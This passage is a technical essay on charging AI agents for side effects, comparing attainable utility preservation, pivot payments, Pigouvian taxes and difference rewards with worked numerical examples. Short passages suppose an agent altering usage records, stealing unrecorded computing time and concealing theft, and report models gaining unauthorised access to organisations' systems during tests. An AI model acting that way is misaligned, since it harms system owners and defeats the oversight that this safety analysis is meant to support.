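The gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The paper called side effects a large and unsolved problem and said AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to such an environment.

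*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for that reward and 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty in place. In this version, the formula averages the differences over the auxiliary goals and leaves out the scale.

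The tasks were to build patterns of grey cells in marked places or to remove red cells. Green cells had no effect on the task reward. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm trained on the task reward alone.

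In the easiest building task, AUP caused 28 percent of the ordinary agent's side effects. When there were more green cells, the figure rose to 63 percent, and the AUP agent also earned less reward. In the removal task, it still caused about three quarters of the ordinary agent's side effects. In the most chaotic task, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39 percent of the ordinary agent's side effects and earned 111 percent of its reward. An agent penalised for any difference from the starting state often caused fewer side effects than AUP in the three static tasks, but in the chaotic task it wandered and usually earned nothing.

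Wainwright and Eckersley, who built SafeLife, had speculated that avoiding side effects must come at the expense of the task. These results show that agents that are still imperfect learners can avoid side effects without doing worse at the task. They also fit the idea that abilities rise and fall together, since a single goal that nobody had chosen for its relevance partly protected the green cells. However, in the main comparison the researchers tested each agent in the eight environments where it had trained, and side effects tended to increase as they added environments. They also could not explain their results with four and eight auxiliary goals, which differed from those in the gridworlds, where extra goals had reduced side effects. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

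### Criticism and recent work

AUP cannot protect anything until the agent has learned its Q-values. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, point out that the agent must learn them either in a training environment, which may differ from the real world, or in the real world, where it may do damage while learning. They also object that AUP doesn't distinguish good large impacts from bad ones. If an agent could stop an epidemic, its penalty would depend on how much its own abilities changed, not on how many people it saved.

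Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. They also adjust λ during use according to how often something goes wrong. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a limit on harm to the people an agent looks after, and contrasts this with AUP, which protects the agent's own options.

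### Rewarding an agent for what others can do

*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, starts from the same contrast. Their agent acts first and then leaves, and others use the same environment afterwards. Until it leaves, its reward is its ordinary reward *r* multiplied by a weight α₁. If its last action takes it from situation *s* to a final situation *s*′, it receives

α₁ *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ α₂ Σⱼ *P*ⱼ *W*ⱼ(*s*′)

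Each *W*ⱼ(*s*′) is one estimate of how much reward others will be able to earn from the state the agent leaves behind, and *P*ⱼ is the probability that this estimate is correct. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

This reward also encourages the agent to help. Replacing *W*ⱼ(*s*′) with the smaller of *W*ⱼ(*s*′) and its value in the initial state removes the credit for improvements but keeps the penalty for harm. Another version uses the lowest *W*ⱼ instead of the average.

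A set of kitchen simulations shows why an agent's own abilities can be a poor guide to the options others lose. In one, cooking with peanuts contaminates the kitchen, which takes one step to clean and two to disinfect. An agent that considered only its own future options just cleaned the kitchen. That would have been enough for the agent, but the next cook had an allergy and could not cook at all. An agent that considered others disinfected it. In another simulation, a tall agent that considered only its own future put the salt on the top shelf, and the next cook, who was shorter, needed an extra step to reach it. When the agent and the next cook had the same abilities, as in a simulation where the agent had to remember to close the fridge, both kinds of agent did equally well.

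The comparison method in these simulations came from work by Krakovna and colleagues on preserving an agent's ability to complete future tasks. *Be Considerate* did not test AUP, but the objection still applies because AUP's Q-values also describe what the agent could do. Adding more auxiliary goals wouldn't solve the problem, because a tall agent can reach the top shelf whatever goal it is pursuing.

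The caring coefficient, α₂, determines how much inconvenience the agent accepts. *Be Considerate* includes a simulation in which two agents work at the same time and share one key to a workshop. When α₂ is below 1/90 (about 0.011), the first agent keeps the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Above that threshold, the first agent returns the key on its way out, which lowers its own score by 1, to −25, and raises the second agent's by 90, to −33. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, so their scores become −33 and −25. This shifts 8 points from the first agent to the second and leaves their total unchanged at −58.

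Too much consideration can also reduce the total. In a version of the workshop where the agents take turns, an agent with a high coefficient carries in extra materials for its successor and loses more by doing so than the successor gains. In another simulation, with three agents, one loses 20 whenever somebody walks through its garden. The first agent walks around the garden if its coefficient for the owner is 1, but if the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer route too.

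Unlike AUP, this approach requires the designer to supply estimates of what other people will want and be able to do, and *Be Considerate* leaves open how to obtain them. If the estimates are wrong, the agent may do harm while trying to help. Other people's rewards may also be on very different scales, so a coefficient of 1 does not necessarily give everyone equal weight.

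## Do the price charge and attainable utility preservation measure the same thing?

When an agent uses something up, both the price charge and attainable utility preservation (AUP) can count the loss. The price charge values what other people can no longer do, while AUP measures what the agent itself can no longer do. They also treat gains differently and compare the agent's action with different alternatives. The formula for a pivot payment that accounts for the future has almost the same form as the AUP penalty, so comparing the two makes these differences precise.

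### A pivot payment that looks ahead

The simplest pivot payment covers a single division of resources. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends it to repeated decisions, where today's choice affects what is possible tomorrow. In each period, people report what they currently know about their own prospects. A planner then chooses the allocation with the highest expected total value, now and in the future, and works out which allocation would have been best for the others if the agent had been absent.

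Call the chosen allocation *a* and the one that would have been best for the others *b*. The agent pays

Σⱼ [*v*ⱼ(*b*) − *v*ⱼ(*a*)] + γ [*W*(*b*) − *W*(*a*)]

The sum runs over everyone except the agent, and *v*ⱼ is what an allocation is worth to person *j* in the current period. *W* is the most that the others could expect to achieve together after that allocation, without the agent, from the next period onwards. The first part of the payment is what the others lose now, and the second is the discounted loss in what they can achieve later.

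Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate this with a machine that can complete one task per period. Suppose the agent has a task worth 10, two other people have tasks worth 6 and 4, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best order is to do the most valuable task first. Without the agent, the others would get 6 now and 4 a period later, which is worth 6 + 3.6 = 9.6. With the agent, they get both one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 9.6 = 8.64, or 0.96 less.

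In the formula, the others' loss now is 6, because none of them uses the machine in this period. But they still have both tasks to do, which are together worth 8.64 in today's terms. If the agent had been absent, only the task worth 4 would remain, which is worth 3.6 in today's terms. The second part of the payment is therefore 3.6 − 8.64 = −5.04, which brings the total down to 0.96. A payment of 6 would be correct only if the agent had permanently prevented the next task from being done.

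A market in turns on the machine would produce the same figure. The last turn is free, since nobody is waiting behind it. The second turn must cost at least 0.4 when it comes up, because the owner of the task worth 4 would pay that much to avoid waiting. That is 0.36 in today's money. The owner of the task worth 6 loses a tenth of its value, or 0.6, by waiting one period, so the first turn must cost at least 0.6 more than the second. The lowest clearing price for the first turn is therefore 0.96.

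Other payment schedules, such as collecting the 0.96 later with interest, would give the agent the same incentives. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that, if people's preferences can vary widely enough, only their schedule is efficient and also meets three conditions: honest reporting is always best, nobody ever wants to leave, and people who no longer affect any decision neither pay nor receive anything. Prompt payment is useful when the payer is an AI agent, which might run out of money or be switched off before a later payment was due.

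### From the AUP penalty to the pivot payment

The comparison that follows comes from neither paper. Let *Q*ₒ(*s*, *a*) be the Q-value of an allocation for all the others together, which is the sum of *v*ⱼ(*a*) plus γ*W*(*a*). The two formulas are then

payment = *Q*ₒ(*s*, *b*) − *Q*ₒ(*s*, *a*)

penalty = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The price charge and attainable utility preservation both compare what somebody could attain after the agent's action with what they could have attained otherwise. Three changes turn the attainable utility preservation penalty into the price charge.

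The value function has to change from the agent's to other people's. This involves more than choosing better auxiliary goals, because AUP evaluates each goal separately, as if the agent could devote everything to it. Suppose one litre of solvent is left. A battery group could use it to make something worth 100 dollars, and a coatings group something worth 60. If an agent has those two projects as its auxiliary goals and uses up the litre, AUP adds the two losses, since the agent could have completed either project. The penalty is 160, before scaling and ignoring discounting. The opportunity cost to the others is only 100, the value of the best use given up, because only one group could have used the solvent.

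To match the price charge, AUP would also have to let gains offset losses. Suppose the agent spends 200 dollars on a machine that is worth 200 dollars to everyone else. Goals that need cash become harder for the agent, and goals that need the machine become easier. AUP adds the sizes of the two changes, even though the others have lost nothing once they have the money.

Finally, the baseline has to change from the agent doing nothing to the best use that others could make of the resources without the agent. In the queue for the machine, suppose the agent's auxiliary goals are to complete the tasks worth 6 and 4 itself. It can complete either one next period, for 5.4 or 3.6, whether it runs its own task now or does nothing, so the penalty is zero. The pivot payment is 0.96 because, without the agent, other people would have used the machine now.

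The same difference appears if the agent leaves its finished work on the machine and then stops. The others lose 0.96 in each further period, and a market rent would keep accruing, but AUP never penalises doing nothing. If the agent breaks the machine before anyone else can use it, the others lose the whole 9.6 and the AUP penalty is 5.4 + 3.6 = 9 before scaling. The two measures are close when the agent destroys something that it could have used much as other people would, but they differ more when it only keeps others waiting.

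The length of the agent's imagined absence matters too. Bergemann and Välimäki calculate *W* as if the agent were absent from every later period. Ng and colleagues note that the payment in their scheme seems to treat an agent as absent from the current step only, which is closer to AUP's comparison with a single step of inaction. A baseline that treats the agent as permanently absent would avoid the error in the off-switch example, because the agent would have no later chance to disable the switch.

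The payment and the agent's benefit are both measured in money, so the payment needs no scale or weight λ. With AUP, the designer has to decide how much task reward a given change in ability is worth.

### How prices include future uses

A designer who charges an agent for a durable good has to distinguish between using it for a while and using it up. Suppose a machine earns a rent of 10 dollars at the end of every year, will last forever, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The rents are together worth

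10/1.05 + 10/1.05² + 10/1.05³ + ... = 10/0.05 = 200 dollars

Buyers would compete for the machine at any price below 200 dollars, because it would earn them more than 5 percent, and above that price they would do better to lend their money out. The price therefore settles at 200 dollars, and an agent that destroys the machine and pays this price has paid for every future use that others have lost. The price is a discounted sum of future earnings, which has the same form as a Q-value for a goal that gives a reward of 10 at every step, with a discount factor of 1/1.05, but no one had to train an agent to estimate it.

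An agent that only borrows the machine costs others much less than its full price. The correct charge is the purchase price plus interest, minus the resale value. If the agent buys the machine for 200 dollars and sells it for 200 a year later, the cost is the 10 dollars of interest it gave up, which equals the rent. If the agent's work wore the machine down so that it sells for only 150, the cost is 60 dollars, made up of 50 in lost value and 10 in interest.

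Bergemann and Välimäki find the same relation between rent and total value when a planner decides each period who gets a single object. Whoever gets it pays (1 − γ) times the total value the others could have gained from it from then on. In the queue, the turn costs 0.96, a tenth of the 9.6 that the machine is worth to the others. This payment doesn't depend on what the current user knows about the object's value to her, so it stays the same while she keeps it.

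Interest rates also determine how much the distant future counts in a price. At 5 percent, a 10 dollar rent due in a hundred years adds about 8 cents to today's price. With AUP, the designer chooses the discount factor, and Turner and colleagues found that this choice also affected learning. In the gridworld with the crate, a factor of about 0.996 worked best. With lower values, the agent incurred a large penalty just for moving, because the Q-values depended mostly on its immediate surroundings. Values closer to 1 required more training. A factor chosen for these reasons is not based on how much future losses matter.

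### The value of keeping a choice open

When people are still learning what a resource is good for, losing it can harm them by more than any of them currently expects to gain from using it. Suppose that without the agent, two groups could use a machine. The first group knows that each period on it is worth 5 to them. For the second, the value is either 0 in every period or 10 in every period, with equal chances, and one trial will show which. Both groups expect 5 from the next period.

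The best plan is to let the second group try the machine and give it to the first group if the trial goes badly. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 10 in every period is worth 100 and receiving 5 is worth 50, so the plan is worth 5 + 0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 50) = 72.5. An agent that takes the machine for one period delays the whole plan and owes a tenth of its value, or 7.25. Of this, 2.25 comes from the chance to switch after learning the result, which Bergemann and Välimäki call an option value. Market rent could include it too. If the second group expected to pay 5 a period later on, it would bid up to 7.25 to hold its trial now, because a good result would benefit it sooner.

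Delay takes away only part of the value of the groups' plan, but an irreversible action removes the choice altogether. Arrow and Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Henry the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, illustrates their idea with a forest that people can clear for farming now or later. Clearing is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. Preserving it for good yields 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it at first and clearing it later yields 140.

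Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest now yields 200. Preserving it for good yields 320 in one outcome and 60 in the other, an expected value of 190, so clearing now is the better of these two plans. But people who wait will learn which outcome is true before they choose, and waiting and then clearing yields 140. They will preserve the forest in the first outcome and clear it in the second, so waiting is worth ½ × 320 + ½ × 140 = 230. The quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, here 230 − 200 = 30.

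An agent that clears the forest costs the others 230, not 190. If an owner could sell everything the forest yields, the price of the land would already be 230, so a designer who added a premium for irreversibility would count the same loss twice. The OECD likewise warns against treating quasi-option value as an extra part of an environmental asset's value. Quasi-option value is a reminder to compare all the available decisions, including waiting.

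Few studies have measured the size of this value. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than questions such as how to value benefits to the rest of the world. A survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. Among 158 respondents, the cost of committing immediately instead of learning for another year was over 75 percent of their average willingness to pay for the improvements.

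The reasoning behind AUP relies on the same three conditions as quasi-option value: uncertainty about the right goal, damage that may be permanent, and a later chance to correct the goal. But quasi-option value falls to zero when further information could not change the decision, whereas the AUP penalty stays the same whether or not anyone will learn anything, because it doesn't include the probability that any particular goal is right.

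### Four cases where the measures disagree

Suppose an agent buys broken pumps and parts for 100 dollars, repairs the pumps and sells them for 150. The price charge is 100. At competitive prices, the buyers have pumps worth about what they paid, so nobody else is worse off. The agent's extra 50 dollars is a claim on resources it has not yet used, and the price charge will count those resources when the agent buys them. AUP counts the money immediately, because having 50 dollars more makes most goals easier to achieve.

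If the agent passes the profit straight to its owner, the agent's own abilities return to where they were, and there is nothing left for AUP to penalise. AUP can therefore discourage an agent from building up its own resources without limiting what its owner accumulates.

The two measures can differ much more when a purchase is cheap. Suppose the agent pays 10 dollars for a program that finds weak passwords and could give it access to thousands of computers. The price is low because the seller can make another copy at almost no cost, so one more customer deprives nobody of anything. AUP measures a large change, since an agent with thousands of computers can do better at almost any goal. Like the price, the dynamic pivot payment doesn't reflect this power, because it calculates the others' future as if the agent were absent and so leaves out what the agent might later do to them with the program.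 If the agent breaks into a computer, it owes a separate payment then.

This fault is serious only if designers will be unable to charge the agent later. If they can, a penalty on the purchase itself is mostly unnecessary and would discourage the agent from buying tools it would use harmlessly. But if the program lets the agent alter the records of what it uses, it will never pay those later charges. That is a good reason to keep some penalty on gains in power alongside a price charge. Designers would have to express λ in dollars, because the scaled AUP penalty has no units.

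Both the price charge and AUP can miss the destruction of something that only its owner values. Suppose a family would pay 5,000 dollars to keep the only photograph of a grandparent, and a stranger would pay 1 dollar for it. Any price from 1 to 5,000 dollars clears the market, since the family keeps the photograph and nobody else wants to buy it. But only a price of 5,000 dollars equals the loss if an agent burns it. A designer who looked up what old photographs usually sell for would charge about 1 dollar. The AUP penalty would also be small, because few goals depend on the photograph. The pivot payment is 5,000 dollars, because the family's valuation is part of *Q*ₒ.

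Neither the price charge nor attainable utility preservation (AUP) credits an agent for benefits that others receive without paying. Suppose an agent burns 30 dollars of fuel to remove a fallen tree from a road, saving drivers time they value at 500 dollars. The price charge is 30 dollars for the fuel, with no credit for the time because no driver paid for it. AUP penalises the agent if the open road lets it reach more places, and adds no penalty or credit for clearing the road if the agent never needs to travel.

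Bergemann and Välimäki's payment is never negative, so the agent cannot earn credit from it. This is because the baseline *b* is the best allocation for the others that the planner could choose. If one of the possible allocations has the agent clearing the road, the baseline already includes the benefit. If the baseline were instead the agent doing nothing, the payment would be 30 − 500, a credit of 470 dollars. *Be Considerate* gives its agent this kind of credit for improvements.

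Bergemann and Välimäki also describe an earlier scheme by Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, in which each agent receives the total value that everyone else gets. This encourages agents to help others. Paying them in cash would be very expensive, but a designer can avoid that expense by only adding the credit to an agent's reward. An agent could profit from blocking a road and then clearing it only if nobody recorded the blocking, because blocking the road costs drivers as much as clearing it saves them.

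### What each measure requires people to know

The dynamic pivot payment requires the most information. Bergemann and Välimäki assume that everyone knows how each person's payoffs depend on her situation and how likely each possible change in that situation is. Only her current situation is private, and it must be statistically independent of the others' situations. The planner must find the best plan for the whole group, and then the best plan with each person left out in turn. With this payment, each person does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do too.

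A planner without this knowledge can try to learn it. Ng and colleagues describe a method that first explores to gather enough data to simulate how events would have gone without each agent. For a class of environments with a simple linear structure, the method's total shortfall from the ideal mechanism grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of episodes. A thousand times more episodes therefore makes the bound on the average shortfall ten times smaller. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies a system that uses payments to make other learning agents take account of externalities while it infers their preferences. It too finds that exploration takes longer when actions change the situations that follow than when each choice stands alone. In the real world, exploring would mean trying allocations that might be bad for people.

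AUP requires no knowledge of anyone else's preferences, but the agent has to learn what it could achieve. Turner and colleagues had the agent explore their gridworlds at random for 4,000 episodes and then spend another 2,000 mostly following what it had learned. This was practical because the gridworlds were small. More training would make the Q-values more accurate, but the agent still wouldn't learn that a family treasures a photograph.

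Buyers and sellers have already made most of the estimates needed for a price charge. To calculate the 0.96 for a turn on the machine, a planner must know who is waiting, what their tasks are worth and how much they mind the delay. If there is a competitive rental market, a designer can instead look up the rent and, for a machine that wears out, the resale price. The designer then relies on the traders' forecasts, so their mistakes about which uses will turn out to be valuable also affect the charge.

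## What harms does a market price leave out?

Suppose two agents each buy a litre of solvent for 60 dollars. One sends its waste for treatment, while the other pours its waste into a stream, and people who fish downstream lose 25 dollars' worth of fish. Both pay the same price because it reflects what the litre was worth to the buyer who goes without it, not what the agent does with it afterwards.

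How much the polluting agent has cost other people depends partly on where its litre came from. If the manufacturer used 60 dollars of labour and materials to make an extra litre, one more litre of waste enters the stream, and other people lose 85 dollars. But if the supply is fixed and the displaced buyer would have poured her waste into the same stream, the fish die whoever gets the litre, so the agent has cost other people only 60 dollars.

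Charging every polluter 25 dollars a litre gives the right total in both cases. With a fixed supply, the displaced buyer would then bid only 35 dollars, so the agent would pay 35 for the solvent and 25 for the waste, for a total of 60. If a designer charges only the AI agent for its waste, the agent may pay too much.

### Adding the damage to the price

The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxes of this kind in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A Pigouvian tax equals the marginal external cost of an activity, which is the extra harm that one more unit of it does to outsiders. With this correction, the agent picks the plan that maximises

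*V*(*a*) − Σₖ *p*ₖ *q*ₖ(*a*) − Σⱼ *d*ⱼ *x*ⱼ(*a*)

where *x*ⱼ(*a*) is the amount of harmful effect *j* that the plan causes and *d*ⱼ is its marginal external cost.

Suppose the catalyst agent uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity for ten furnace runs, at 100 dollars a run. The first run is worth 1,050 dollars to the company, and each later run is worth 100 dollars less than the one before. The tenth is worth 150 dollars and an eleventh would be worth 50, so an agent that pays only for electricity stops after ten. Suppose also that the fumes from each run do 300 dollars of damage to the neighbours, an invented figure that someone would have to estimate in practice. An agent that pays for this damage as well as the electricity stops after seven runs.

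| | Runs | Value to company | Electricity | Filters | Harm to neighbours | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for fumes | 10 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Charge for fumes | 7 | 5,250 | 700 | 0 | 2,100 | 2,450 |
| Charge for fumes, filter on sale | 9 | 5,850 | 900 | 1,080 | 0 | 3,870 |

In the last row, the agent can pay 120 dollars a run for a filter that removes the fumes, and it does so because the filter costs less than the charge. A surcharge on electricity would give it no reason to buy the filter, which wouldn't reduce its electricity use. The charge therefore has to apply to the fumes, and someone has to measure them.

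If each run did more harm than the last, charging every run for the harm done by the final one would collect more than the total damage. A charge that rises with each run avoids this.

### Bargaining over the harm

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people can often settle such harms themselves. Suppose there is no filter, and each run does 300 dollars of damage, all of it to one laundry that dries its sheets outdoors. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the company can buy its permission for the seven runs that are each worth more than 300 dollars after paying for electricity. If the company has a right to emit fumes, the laundry can pay it to cancel the last three runs, which are worth 250, 150 and 50 dollars to the company. The furnace runs seven times in either case, and the legal right determines only who pays whom.

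Coase also stressed that both sides contribute to a harm of this kind. If the laundry could dry its sheets indoors for 500 dollars in total, the best plan would be ten runs and indoor drying. A tax fixed at 300 dollars a run would still limit the company to seven runs, but the two businesses could reach the better plan by bargaining.

This works when rights are clear and bargaining takes little time or money, but Coase acknowledged that it often takes a lot. If the same damage were spread over 10,000 households, each would lose 3 cents a run, too little to be worth negotiating over. Each household could also hope that the others would pay. If every household had a right to refuse, any one could hold out for most of the gain. Software that negotiated for each household might reduce the time and money spent on bargaining, but households would still have reasons to hold out or let others pay.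 The software also could not find out what people not yet born would accept.

Coase's argument depends on people knowing what each option is worth to them. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* describes work by Scheid and colleagues (2024) on two agents that are still learning this. The agents may be unable to reach the outcome with the highest total value without property rights, but a version of Coase's result holds when there are suitable payments between them.

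### A market for every effect

In 1969, Kenneth Arrow suggested treating each external effect as a separate good. "Fumes from this furnace at this laundry" would have a price, and the furnace's owner would have to pay it to the laundry. If every external effect had a competitive market, the argument that prices equal the cost to others would apply to fumes as well as electricity.

Arrow also saw that these markets would rarely be competitive, because each would have only one buyer and one seller. A hundred furnaces and 10,000 households would need a million markets, one for each pair of furnace and household. Neither trader in a pair could trade with anyone else instead, so the no-surplus condition would fail.

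Tradable emission permits treat a ton of gas from any factory as the same good, so that many firms can trade it. The permit price shows what it costs firms to emit one ton less, which equals the damage from a ton only if the authority has issued the right number of permits.

David Starrett showed in 1972 that Arrow's markets may have no clearing price, because a victim's losses are limited. Suppose the laundry earns 2,400 dollars in clean air and loses 300 for each furnace run. After eight runs it closes, and a ninth costs it nothing. At any price above zero, the laundry does best by selling an unlimited number of permissions and closing, but the company wants ten at most. At a price of zero, the laundry sells none and the company wants ten. A legal limit on sales can restore a clearing price. If the laundry may sell at most eight permissions, the market clears at 300 dollars with seven sold.

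The same limit on losses can mislead a designer who uses a Pigouvian tax. At 300 dollars a run, the agent stops after seven runs. The company then has 4,550 dollars after electricity and the laundry has 300, for a total of 4,850. With ten runs, the laundry closes and the company has 5,000 dollars, so letting it close is better by 150. If the laundry earned 2,700 dollars in clean air, keeping it open would be better by 150. The tax is 300 dollars a run in both cases because it is based on marginal damage, which isn't enough to determine which outcome has the higher total.

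Once the laundry has closed, the marginal damage is zero. A designer who measured it then would charge nothing for fumes, and the agent would still run the furnace ten times. A pivot payment avoids this fault because it compares totals. It would charge the agent the laundry's entire loss for ten runs.

### Rare and very large harms

When an action might do damage, the natural charge is the probability of the damage multiplied by its size. Suppose an agent is seeking a catalyst worth 40,000 dollars, and the experiment to find it could cause 100 billion dollars of damage. If the chance of damage is one in a million, the charge is 100,000 dollars and the agent should not run the experiment. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the charge is 1,000 dollars and the experiment is probably worthwhile. The decision depends on the probability, and for a kind of accident that has never happened,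 there is no record from which to estimate it.

Charging an agent's owner only for damage that occurs avoids the need to estimate its probability, but it undercharges when the damage could exceed what the owner can pay. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 100 billion dollars of damage, and the owner has 10 million dollars. The expected damage is 100,000 dollars, but the owner's expected payment is only 10 dollars. An insurance premium would put a market price on the risk, but insurers have limited funds too. An insurer that could pay out at most a billion dollars would need only about 1,000 dollars to cover its expected claims, which is 1 percent of the expected damage.

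A deduction from the agent's reward doesn't depend on what its owner can afford. But the agent would still need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before it acted, and it could not safely learn that probability by trial and error.

### When developers and regulators disagree

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies Pigouvian taxes on AI developers who are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society. In its two-period model, each additional user of one developer's algorithm does a little harm to every household, and nobody knows how much. The developer can first release the algorithm to a limited number of users, which may reveal more about the harm, and then decide whether to release it to everyone.

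Suppose 1,000 households would each pay 10 dollars to use an algorithm, and its developer suffers the same harm as any one household. Releasing the algorithm is worthwhile for society if each user is expected to do no more than about 1 cent of harm to each household. Without regulation, the developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it would release the algorithm even if each user were expected to do up to 10 dollars of harm to each household.

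A tax on actual damage corrects this if everyone agrees about the risk. But suppose society expects each user to cause 2 cents of harm per household, and the developer expects half a cent. Society expects about 20 dollars of harm per user, so the algorithm should not go on general release. The developer releases it because they expect a cost of about 5 dollars per user, including the tax, and a developer who expected no harm would expect to pay no tax.

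The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, using society's estimate of the harm. In the second period, this tax leads to the right decision after a small correction for the harm the developer expects to suffer itself. Testing is harder to tax correctly because an optimistic developer expects good results, so it values testing more and tests on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, but the developer would claim to be pessimistic if that lowered its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues show that when beliefs are private, the best tax with a fixed rate per user gets the amount of testing right only on average.

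Under one proposal, regulators would set the number of test users directly, then use the results to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. In the model behind the proposal, this achieves the best outcome for society whatever the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each uses its full allowance of test users. The rule also works when a developer can't pay more than its sales revenue, whereas a tax on actual damage fails under that limit even if everyone agrees about the risk.

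Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could copy their rule by confiscating the revenue of any developer who chose a different number of users. Their result is therefore an argument against a fixed rate per user, which is how a price works, but not against every charge. It also relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that outcomes should be judged by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so the model offers no remedy if society is also too optimistic. The second is that withdrawing the algorithm ends the harm. If it doesn't, a limit on test users would still reduce the chance of a catastrophe during testing, but approval at the second stage would come too late to prevent one.

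### Taking without paying

A price charge covers only what an agent buys. If the agent takes something without permission, there is no invoice, so the formula records the quantity as zero. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

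Charging an agent market prices can even encourage it to steal. An agent that pays 3 dollars an hour for computing time saves 3 dollars for every hour it obtains without a record, whether it spends real money or its designers deduct the charge from its reward. AUP doesn't depend on recorded charges, but it would treat stolen computing time the same as rented time that was equally useful to the agent.

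If the owner does notice, the market price may still be less than the loss, as it was with the family's photograph. The owner may also have to investigate what happened and repair the damage.

The economist Gary Becker explained in 1968 how a fine can allow for offences that nobody detects. If owners notice one theft in twenty, the fine for a caught thief must be twenty times the loss for the expected fine to equal the loss. An agent may be unable to pay that much. It also has a reason to conceal what it takes, because halving the chance of detection halves the expected fine. Charging agents works only if they can't easily avoid paying, so access controls and monitoring have to prevent most theft.

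### Charging learning agents for crowding

Researchers have tested charges for externalities on learning agents, mostly in small simulations where they knew exactly how much harm each action did. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses the simplest case, a choice between two roads. One road always costs a driver 1. The other costs a driver the fraction of all drivers who use it. Since the second road is never worse than the first, selfish drivers all take it, and it costs each of them 1. If half of them took each road, the average cost would be 0.75.

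Better learning does not close this gap, because each driver is already making the best choice for itself. A toll of 0.5 on the crowded road would close it. This toll equals the marginal external cost when half the drivers use that road. At that point both roads cost a driver 1, including the toll, so no driver wants to switch. The average cost to society is 0.75, which excludes the toll because it is a payment rather than a loss to society.

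A *difference reward* builds such a charge into what an agent learns from. If *G*(*z*) is the total reward of the whole group and *G*(*z*₋ᵢ) is what the total would be without agent *i*, then agent *i* receives

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)

When the total is the sum of everyone's rewards, this difference equals the agent's own reward minus what the others lose because the agent is there. It is like a pivot payment, except that the others' actions stay the same when the agent is removed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early account of the method, explains why it suits large groups. If each of 168 agents receives the group's total, an agent can hardly tell what its own action contributed. Subtracting the total without that agent removes much of the noise from the others' actions.

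Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, tested difference rewards on 100 agents visiting a beach with six sections. A section with *x* visitors has a total value of *x*e^(−*x*/6), which peaks at six visitors. If the visitors share that value equally, the sixth gains 0.368 and reduces the other five visitors' combined share by 0.334, so its difference reward is positive. A seventh would gain 0.311 and reduce the others' combined share by 0.339, making its difference reward negative.

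The best arrangement puts six agents in each of five sections and the remaining 70 in the last, for a total of 11.04. As with the laundry, once a section is badly overcrowded, further visitors do almost no harm. Agents trained on difference rewards did better than those trained on the value of their own section or of the whole beach, but they never reached 11.04. One likely reason is that they started out evenly spread, with about 17 in each section. Moving to another section then changes an agent's difference reward by less than 0.01, which gives the agent little to learn from.

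Malialis and colleagues used a reward that grouped sections and penalised agents in an overcrowded section according to the state of the whole group. Every grouping they compared beat difference rewards, and one reached the best possible total. So an accurate charge for harm is not always the easiest for agents to learn from.

Related methods have worked in simulated data networks, where sending each message by the route that currently looks shortest can slow later traffic. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* calls these delays "side-effects". Shortest-path routing had routing costs up to 32 percent higher than routing by agents whose rewards accounted for these effects, even though the shortest-path method had more information.

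### Learning the tax

Difference rewards require a way to calculate what would happen without each agent. LOPT, Hua and colleagues' system, has to discover a suitable tax by trial and error. A central planner observes the environment and everyone's actions, takes a share of each agent's reward as tax, and distributes allowances from the proceeds. The planner learns to maximise the total of the agents' original rewards, while the agents learn from their rewards after taxes and allowances.

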